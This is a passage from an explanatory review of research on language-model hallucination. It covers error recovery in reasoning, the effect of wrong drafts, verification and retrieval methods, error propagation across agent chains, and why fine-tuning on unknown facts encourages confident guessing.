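Adding this skill after pretraining was harder. Ye and colleagues tried LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, on a model pretrained only on error-free solutions, but found no significant improvement. Updating all the weights worked, but took at least as much compute as pretraining on corrected mistakes. Tsui had more success with LoRA, using 5,306 examples of corrections. The ordinary text used to train Tsui's models before fine-tuning probably included some corrections, whereas the pretraining data for Ye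 and colleagues' model had none.

Tsui's test was also different. It placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message, for example "The answer is 3" after "What is the answer of 1 + 1?". The "blind spot" compares how often the model then reaches the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

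If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors, a gap called its blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason. Fine-tuning on corrections reduced it by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%.

Planted errors may be much easier to recognise than natural ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and attributed them to the user; the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The results for "Wait" also come from answers known to be wrong, whereas in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

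### Recovering from one false step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in longer chains of reasoning that had led Google's Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer. They then deleted everything after the altered step and had the model continue. In 45.3% of 21,238 continuations, the model ignored the error and still got the answer right, which they call bypass. In 26.9%, it pointed out the error and corrected it. In the other 27.8%, it gave a wrong answer, which they call error propagation.

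The split between bypass and correction is unreliable. Another model labeled the continuations, and changing its instructions moved the share of successful continuations labeled as bypasses from 4% to 89%. Human annotators classed many of the continuations that the model had labeled as corrections as bypasses instead, so explicit correction is probably rarer than 26.9%.

Errors spread much more often on harder tasks. When a number in its reasoning was changed, the model gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems and 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task. On the easy problems, the model can often reach the answer without relying on the step it has just written. Earlier errors also spread more often. Across all tasks, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning spread 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through.

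A small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more resistant, with propagation rates of 3% to 17% depending on the question set. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found similar resistance in nine open reasoning models. They interrupted the models' correct reasoning with random characters, wrong steps or invented mathematical facts, then sampled eight continuations. For nearly all problems, most of the eight still reached the right answer.

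Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seemed to help the models recover. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, it removed many of these expressions, and accuracy fell even though the paraphrase was meant to preserve the content. Recovery could also lengthen the reasoning, which more than tripled after some interruptions. All nine models had already solved every problem in the test, so the test measured how well they return to a solution they can find, not how they cope with errors on problems too hard for them.

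### Reviewing a wrong draft

A model that reviews a finished draft can check the whole answer, but the draft can also mislead it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to verify each one, and asked for a new solution. Across eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles, accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models solved the problems from scratch.

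The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 88% to 82%, while it lowered that of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%. Across four sets of competition problems, GPT-5 and two Gemini models never lost more than about six points from one wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues did not test these three models on the other tasks.

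Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. To see why, Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so a program can count how many changes turn one solution into another. The models' solutions were closer to a wrong draft when they had read it first than when they worked from scratch. They seemed to reject the draft's answer but still follow part of its method.

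Repeated review can make answers worse. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it kept revising its own answer, but more accurate when researchers sampled separate answers and took the most common one. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned it to start afresh after finding an error. On one set of competition problems, this raised its accuracy when given a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it achieved without a draft. The gains on three other sets were only 2 to 7 points, and the model also made less use of correct drafts.

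A wrong final answer can have a similar effect even without any reasoning shown. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in conversations where either the user had suggested a wrong answer or the model appeared to have given one earlier. On spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% after a user's wrong suggestion and 37% after wrong answers in the model's earlier turns.

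Repetition made the effect stronger. In three small open models, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. The models' answers also became more uniform, and after ten mistakes Gemma 2 9B chose the same option every time it answered a given question. Semantic entropy would miss an error repeated this consistently.

Nam and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with wrong answers planted in the training prompts. Average accuracy after a planted mistake was 43% to 60% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But this training did not reliably help models correct their own answers over several attempts. Learning to ignore a bad suggestion restores a model's usual accuracy but does not help it solve problems it could not already solve.

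These losses seem to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that wrong totals in the history did not affect thinking models. The studies differ in the input they gave the models and in how much the models could reason.

| Study | What the model saw | Reasoning before the answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Wrong running totals | Yes | Almost none |
| von Recum and colleagues | One disrupted step, on a problem the model could solve | Yes | Usually small |
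| Cheng and colleagues | A complete wrong solution to a fairly hard problem | Yes | Often 10 to 20 points lower, but less in the strongest models |
| Nam and colleagues | A wrong final answer, often repeated | Little or none in most models | Often more than a third lower |

A complete wrong solution suggests a method to the model, whereas a wrong total does not suggest a wrong way to do the next addition, which the model can easily do anyway. Cheng and colleagues also chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, so a model was less likely to reach the answer on its own. The large losses in Nam and colleagues' study may partly reflect the limited reasoning ability of most of their models. This explanation fits all four results, but none of the studies varied the type of error, the difficulty and the amount of reasoning together.

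### Checking claims without the draft

Chain-of-verification, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, tries to keep the draft from influencing the review. In its more careful versions, the model works in four steps:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It lists questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question in a new context, without seeing the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

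The third step should help because a model that can't see the draft has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its false claims when asked about them in a new session.

The wording of the check also matters. "Was she born in 1942?" repeats the suspect claim, and Nam and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion can sway a model even when it comes from the user. Asking "When was she born?" leaves the claim out. The last step still carries some risk because the model sees the draft again and could repeat its mistakes.

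A new context can't supply a fact the model never learned, so developers often combine these checks with a search for evidence. *SERC* (2026) describes a correction method based on error-correcting codes, which find damage in a transmitted message by running many small checks on a few symbols each. An 8-billion-weight model with this method had higher factual precision than a 14-billion-weight model using chain-of-verification with retrieved documents. But a system can also raise its precision by deleting doubtful claims instead of correcting them.

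### Looking up the answer

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web before the model writes, adds the most relevant passages to the context, and instructs the model to answer from them. The model can then copy an obscure person's birthday from a page instead of guessing it, and a reader can check the page. But the search has to find the right page, and the model has to read it correctly and cite it for the right claim.

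Research agents repeat this process many times, planning searches and summarising what they find before writing a report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) split the work of six agents into separate claims and compared each with the pages the agent had retrieved. They counted a claim as fabricated if none of the retrieved evidence supported it, and as misattributed if the cited page did not support it but another retrieved page did.

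| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other agents had hallucinated on them most, and rewrote the other 25 so that they had no answer. A claim counted as fabricated may also be true, since the model could have recalled it from its weights. All the agents used search, so the figures show which errors remain with search but not how many it prevents.

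Searching makes misattribution possible, and a citation may make readers less likely to check the claim. The agents also overlooked evidence they had found. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages, looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups, and found that the agents ignored 84% of the smaller groups and 74% of the larger ones. A fact that appears in only one source may therefore be easier to miss than one repeated on many pages.

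Search also didn't reliably help the agents recognise when to abstain. Zhan and colleagues gave them 25 answerable factual questions and 25 unanswerable ones. Gemini answered 12% of the answerable questions correctly and recognised none of the unanswerable ones. Salesforce's agent recognised 80% of the unanswerable questions but answered none of the answerable ones correctly. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on both sets.

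### Errors that pass from one step to the next

An agent that accepts an unsupported claim early may plan its later searches around it. Zhan and colleagues used a language model to look for planned steps that relied on earlier hallucinated claims. Such steps made up only 0.2% to 1.8% of all planned steps in the five agents whose plans were visible.

They also linked errors into chains, connecting a later error to an earlier one if the earlier claim implied it or if a later step was built on it. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that began a link came in the first third of the work. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that early errors cascade. But the start of a link has to come before its end. If two errors fell at random points in the work, the earlier one would be in the first third 56% of the time:

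$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

The timing is therefore weak evidence that early errors are especially dangerous. A link between two errors also doesn't prove that one caused the other, because both could come from the same misread page.

Planting the errors gives clearer evidence. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes, a writer turned them into prose and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each later agent received only the previous one's text. After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 tasks, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

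In one example, Boeing's cost of sales was misstated as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst used the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributed the increase to supply chain problems. The reviewer had no filings to check the report against and approved it. Errors became harder to spot as they moved along the chain. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o detected 72% of them after the first stage and 51% in the final report.

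Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the chain.

| | No checks | One check at the end | Checks between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checks between stages reduced error survival by 42.2 points compared with a check at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the checks between stages passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only flag errors. The small difference between a final check and no check is therefore probably due to chance. A fairer test would send the report flagged by the final check back for correction.

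In about a third of the errors the checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one. This left gaps in the reports and, according to Singh and Pawar, explains most of the fall in the consistency score.

The first check caught 75.4% of the 346 planted errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. Only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text when the last check ran, and it caught roughly four in ten of those, or 10.7% of the original 346. Singh and Pawar take the 10.7% to mean that nearly 90% of errors can no longer be fixed by that point, but their reading counts errors that were no longer in the text.

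The checks were simple programs that compared each number with reference answers, which most real systems lack. A company could check against its original filings instead, but its software would first have to work out which figure in the filings each number in the report was meant to match.

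## Why might training on facts a model lacks teach it to fabricate?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may teach a model to invent an answer when it could say "I don't know". The people who write the example answers often know things the model doesn't. A model that learns to answer those questions as confidently as the writers do may then answer other questions the same way, whether or not it has the facts.

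### How the argument developed

The AI researcher Leo Gao made the argument in a 2021 post, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate what people did in a set of demonstrations. Someone who knows a chemist's birthday simply writes it down. A model that doesn't know the birthday can imitate the sentence, but it has to fill in a date. If *h* is the hidden fact and *x* is the text, the model's probability of writing *x* is

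$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling text from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a birthday and then writing as if the guess were an observed fact. Gao considers the worst feature of this failure to be that the text contains no sign that the date was a guess.

"Miscalibrated" has an unusual meaning here, which is that the model's wording is overconfident rather than its probabilities. A model can be well calibrated by Kalai and colleagues' measure and still state one date without expressing any doubt.

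Gao's examples were GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned mainly from pretraining. People who write web pages also know things a model doesn't, so a base model may learn to guess before SFT begins. OpenAI applied the argument to fine-tuning when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. It gave three reasons why false answers were hard to fix, one of which was that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the human demonstrator knows.

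John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, developed the idea in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of connected facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph into answers. The example answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report what it knows if the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*. But if the graph lacks the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, the example answer "Solo" teaches the model to produce a title even when it doesn't know the right one.

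The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote up and extended Schulman's argument. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applies it only to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. When a model summarises a document, the facts are in the prompt, and when it writes a story, invention is the point. For factual questions, the argument has four steps:

1. The author of the example answer knows the fact.
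2. The base model does not.
3. The loss rewards the model for producing the author's answer anyway.
4. The model therefore learns to give answers of that kind whether or not it knows the facts.

### A worked example

Suppose the fine-tuning data ask where each of 100 obscure chemists was born. The base model knows none of the answers, and the names give it no clues, so it can only respond to all 100 questions in the same way. The correct answers are London for 40 chemists, Paris for 30, Berlin for 20 and Vienna for 10. Treating each answer as one token, the average loss is

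$$L = -\sum_a f_a \log q_a$$

where *f<sub>a</sub>* is the share of examples with answer *a* and *q<sub>a</sub>* is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two are equal for every answer.

| London | Paris | Berlin | Vienna | "I don't know" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 1.28 |
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.52 |
| 36% | 27% | 18% | 9% | 10% | 1.39 |
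| 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 1.97 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution of answers in the data. "I don't know" never appears there, so giving it a probability of *u* and scaling down the probabilities of the cities to make room adds −log(1 − *u*) to the loss. If the base model initially said "I don't know" half the time, training would push that rate towards zero.

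Suppose users ask about 100 new chemists with the same spread of birthplaces. If the model picks cities at random in the proportions it learned, it will name the right city about 30 times (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30) and a wrong one about 70 times, even though every example answer in its training was true.

The opposite mismatch teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer. Suppose a model has learned 100 facts, but the person writing the training examples knows only 60 of them and writes "I don't know" for the other 40. If the questions give no clue to which facts the writer knows, the loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 40% on every question. Both mismatches can occur in the same dataset, since the model may have learned less than the writer about chemistry and more about football.

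### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models learn this kind of shared response. They call it a "blind guess", the single distribution of responses that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

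Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the answer attached to example *i*. For SFT, this is the distribution of answers in those examples, as with the chemists. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this distribution when given new questions on unfamiliar subjects.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. To measure familiarity, they gave the base model a few worked examples and recorded the probability it assigned to the right letter. A question counted as unfamiliar if this probability was below about 70%, so the unfamiliar group includes many questions the base model could partly answer. Half of the training examples were familiar and half were unfamiliar.

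The two versions of the training data differed only in their unfamiliar examples. The right answers to these were spread evenly over the four letters in the first version and were half B and half C in the second. The right answers to familiar examples were spread evenly in both. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first version approached an even spread over the four letters, and those of the model trained on the second approached 50% B and 50% C. The unfamiliar examples must therefore have caused the difference.

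In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and allowed the model to abstain. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three ways of labelling the training data.

| Answers in the training data | What the model did as test questions became less familiar |
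|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | Gave more and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and the right answer for the rest | Said "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same share of "I don't know" answers, placed without regard to familiarity | Said "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

The last row shows that adding "I don't know" to the data is not enough. The model learns when to abstain only if those answers are attached to questions that are unfamiliar to it. Whoever prepares the data therefore has to test the base model first, and refusals written for one model may not suit another. Relabelling is also harder for long answers, because it means removing the unfamiliar details and keeping the rest.

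These results show that unfamiliar examples shape what a model does when it doesn't know an answer, but not that they make it wrong more often. By definition, the base model already got most unfamiliar trivia questions wrong, and all three conditions included unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the model's response to unfamiliar questions depends on the scoring. With 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, guessing at random among four options scores −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when abstaining scored 0.

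The pattern also applies to reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. If all the unfamiliar statements in a reward model's training data are true, it learns to give unfamiliar statements high scores, even false ones. Its scores could then reward a language model for inventing things. Kang and colleagues therefore trained one reward model on text from Llama 2 7B itself, whose statements about unfamiliar subjects are mostly false, and another on text from GPT-3.5. They used each to fine-tune Llama 2 7B and measured the share of factual claims in its answers that were true.

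| Task | SFT only | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | Reward model trained on Llama's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

For example, when prompted about the television show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model generated a description of a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The output of the model trained with the more cautious reward model described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is right about the puppets but wrong about the format. The reward model's caution may not explain all of the gains, because the Llama-based reward model had also trained on text more like the answers it later scored.

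### Training small models on the output of larger ones

Developers often fine-tune a small model on answers from a larger one because it is cheaper than paying people to write them. The larger model usually knows much more, so by this argument its answers will contain many facts the small model lacks. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more. Goldberg added that they might learn to decline questions they could answer if ChatGPT had declined them.

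Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied such models by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations collected from public sources. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But when the model was asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, its answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's mostly correct one, while the content was completely wrong.

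The models quickly learned to imitate ChatGPT's confident tone. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the original LLaMA model's outputs had an authoritative tone, compared with 99% after fine-tuning on 20 million tokens of imitation data, about the same as for ChatGPT. But the models' accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on broad ChatGPT data | After fine-tuning on ChatGPT answers to similar questions |
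|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The fall after broad training fits Schulman's prediction, but a change in answer style could explain it more simply. The test required an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model that had learned to reply in ChatGPT's conversational style could lose points for a correct answer. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that the conversational data may have clashed with the format of the tests.

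The last column counts against a simple version of the argument, because training on about 6,000 short questions and answers written by ChatGPT raised accuracy even though some of the answers were probably new to LLaMA. The models may have learned the expected format, or become better at recalling facts they already had. Gudibande and colleagues did not sort the examples by whether LLaMA already had the facts, and their scores do not separate wrong answers from refusals. Their study is good evidence that a small model can copy a larger one's tone without its knowledge, but it doesn't show that unknown facts caused the errors.

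The concern has continued with newer methods. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* warns that a "student" model can learn its "teacher's" style and confidence without its accuracy. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation but failed afterwards, and attributes some of the failures, mostly on factual questions, to overconfidence passed on from the teacher.

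Training the student on several of the teacher's answers to each question, instead of one, may help. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that this reduced hallucination. When the teacher is uncertain, its answers vary, and the student learns from that variation. But if the teacher has learned a fact that the student hasn't, the answers will all agree, so this method can't fix the mismatch in knowledge that worried Schulman.

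### What the argument depends on

The fourth step of the argument does not necessarily follow from the other three, because a model can also lower its loss by memorising the new answers. Goldberg considers this harmless but of little use, since it only helps with questions in the training data. The harm comes if the model instead generalises, learning to produce a plausible title or city whenever someone asks for one.

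The argument in Goldberg's essay is about what the model will do when asked about the next film it doesn't know. A reader who commented on the essay objected that training on the "Solo" example makes the model more likely to answer "Solo" next time, which is what the trainer wants, but that is true of this one question. During the first pass through the data, the model can get better at new examples only by learning what the examples have in common, such as what kind of answer to give. Memorising particular answers helps only when the examples are repeated. If the argument is right, the habit of guessing should appear early in training, before the model has learned many of the new facts.

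The model must also be able to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. If it can't, examples with familiar answers would teach it to answer everything as well as unfamiliar ones do, and removing the unfamiliar ones wouldn't help. Kang and colleagues' relabelled model could do this to some extent, since it abstained more on unfamiliar questions it had not seen in training. But Cheang and colleagues found that training a model to refuse works much less well when a familiar name leads it to a wrong answer.

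Another reader pointed to OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models hallucinated less after SFT than either before it or after further reinforcement learning. Those tests counted invented details in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts. They show that SFT can reduce one kind of hallucination, but they didn't cover the questions Goldberg had in mind.

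The argument still has support. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning answered questions whether or not it knew the answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues conclude in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) that example answers beyond the base model's knowledge drive hallucination.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour a different explanation, in which new facts interfere with similar ones the model already holds. They measure only errors on questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Gao's argument mainly predicts confident guesses about facts the model never knew, so a model could have both problems.

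## What happens when unknown facts are added to the fine-tuning data?

If the argument about knowledge mismatch is right, fine-tuning a model on more facts that it lacks should make it less accurate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They built training sets with the same size and mix of question types but different shares of unknown facts. They first had to work out which facts the base model already contained.

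### Four grades of knowledge

They call their method SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They put each question to the base model with ten different prompts, each containing four random worked examples of the same type of question. For each prompt, they collected the model's greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. The grade depends on which of these answers are right.

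| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda, though some prompts drew "Belmopan") | 25% |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist, but the greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor") | 17% |
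| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County, but the model named various US states) | 34% |

An answer had to match the reference exactly, so a correct paraphrase counted as wrong. When the researchers checked 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong. After fine-tuning on other questions, the models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions graded unknown, which supports the grading. Identifying unknown facts by a low P(True) for the correct answer was less reliable, because fine-tuned models later got many more of those questions right.

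"Unknown" here means only that the model doesn't produce the answer. The model may still have stored the fact, as Gekhman and colleagues later found in *Inside-Out* and Calderon and colleagues found in stronger models.

### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The base model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in a Google model family. The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered 12 relations, such as birthplace, spouse and capital city. Each training set had 6,142 examples. No subject or answer in the training examples appeared in the test questions, so memorising training answers couldn't help on the test.

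Gekhman and colleagues considered inventing the unknown facts but used real ones. Most facts that a model hasn't learned concern subjects that appeared in its training data, so facts about made-up people and places would have been untypical. A false birthplace for a real person might have contradicted something the model had already learned instead of adding to it.

The researchers trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point it reproduced every training answer. They also tested the version that did best on a separate set of questions, usually reached after five to ten epochs. Choosing that version is called early stopping.

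The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. When half the examples in the dataset were known and half unknown, the model had learned most of the known ones but few of the unknown ones by the early-stopping point, and its test accuracy was 43.0%. By the end of training, it had learned the rest, and its accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

Because the datasets were all the same size, those with more unknown examples had fewer known ones, which might itself have lowered accuracy. To check, the researchers removed the unknown examples from each dataset and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the unknown examples had been neither useful nor harmful. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full datasets did worse than those trained on only the known examples, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples.

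Long training alone does not explain the drop in accuracy, because models trained only on known examples lost very little between early stopping and the fiftieth epoch.

### Putting a number on the harm

After every epoch, Gekhman and colleagues recorded test accuracy and counted the known and unknown examples that the model had learned so far. They then fitted a linear formula to the results from all the datasets:

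$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here *N*<sub>kn</sub> and *N*<sub>unk</sub> are the numbers of known and unknown examples learned, and |*D*| is the size of the dataset. Learning known examples raises accuracy, and learning unknown ones lowers it by about as much. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

Suppose that the model is fine-tuned on the dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown examples, and that by the early-stopping point it has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones. These figures are invented for illustration. The known examples it has learned then make up 45% of the whole dataset, and the unknown examples it has learned make up 5%.

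| Stage | Known examples learned, as a share of the dataset | Unknown examples learned, as a share of the dataset | Accuracy from the formula | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 0.45 | 0.05 | 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8% | 43.0% |
| After 50 epochs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4% | 38.8% |

The formula gives a fall of 3.4 points, close to the measured 4.2, but both of its accuracies are two to three points too low. Changing the invented figures would not fix this, because the formula gives only 40.6% even for a model that has learned every known example and no unknown ones. It is therefore a better guide to the direction and rough size of the effect than to the accuracy of any one model. The 86% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because consecutive epochs of the same run give similar results, so they are not independent.

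The harm extended to types of questions that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues set aside seven relations, such as who wrote a book or founded a company, and dropped five others that were too similar to the training relations. Unknown training examples lowered accuracy by up to 6 points on the new relations, compared with up to 14 on the training relations. The formula for the new relations had smaller coefficients, 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones.

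Learning new answers to "Where is this place?" made the model worse at answering "Who founded this company?" Gekhman and colleagues say this supports the idea that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for, but the interference that Kaplan and colleagues propose could have the same effect.

### Why moderately known facts taught the most

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on a single grade of fact, again with 6,142 examples. The "natural mix" in the table has the four grades in the same proportions as the source data. The last two columns give accuracy at the end of training on particular grades of test question.

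| Training examples | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, 50 epochs | Maybe known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

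Training only on unknown facts did the most damage, cutting overall accuracy from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% at the end of training. Accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The base model had answered all of these correctly with every prompt, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the new errors. Accuracy on unknown questions rose from 0.6% to only 3.2%. Accuracy on weakly known questions also rose, from 6.5% to 12.2%.

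Training on maybe known facts worked better than training only on the facts the model knows best. The model scored about ten points higher on maybe known questions and less than one point lower on highly known ones. This is probably because the base model already produces highly known answers whatever the prompt, so training on them leaves little to correct. Maybe known examples train the model to produce answers that it has stored but sometimes misses. With early stopping, the natural mix of facts did just as well, so a dataset may need only some maybe known examples.

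### Relabelling the unknown examples

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to all the unknown examples in the half-and-half dataset with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions with early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs. At both points, it was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered. The relabelling reduced the share of all test questions that the model answered correctly, to about 36% with early stopping and 34% after 50 epochs.

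| Answers to unknown training examples | Stage | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about five wrong answers for every right answer it lost. The new model declined 41% of the test questions, but only a third were unknown to the base model, so some of the refusals were unnecessary. Relabelling didn't entirely remove the effect of long training. Accuracy on the answered questions held steady, but the model declined more often, so the share of all questions answered correctly fell by about two percentage points.

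### Small models trained on a larger model's answers

In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested a version of Schulman's prediction about small models, using two LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model answered a set of trivia questions, and its answers became a training set, with "I don't know" replacing the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on each of the two sets and tested it on about 17,500 new questions.

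The table gives averages over five versions, trained for one to five epochs.

| Source of the training answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Wee and Baghdadi report that training on the larger model's answers increased wrong answers by 125% on average, and they conclude that this confirms the hypothesis. But right answers also increased. On average, the model declined about 1,570 fewer questions, giving 787 more right answers and 787 more wrong ones. The two models would tie if scored by right minus wrong answers.

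The larger model got more of the training questions right, so its dataset contained fewer "I don't know" answers. That alone could have made the smaller model more likely to answer, whether or not the facts were new to it. A fairer test would use the same number of "I don't know" answers in both training sets and vary only whether those answers were assigned to questions the smaller model couldn't answer.

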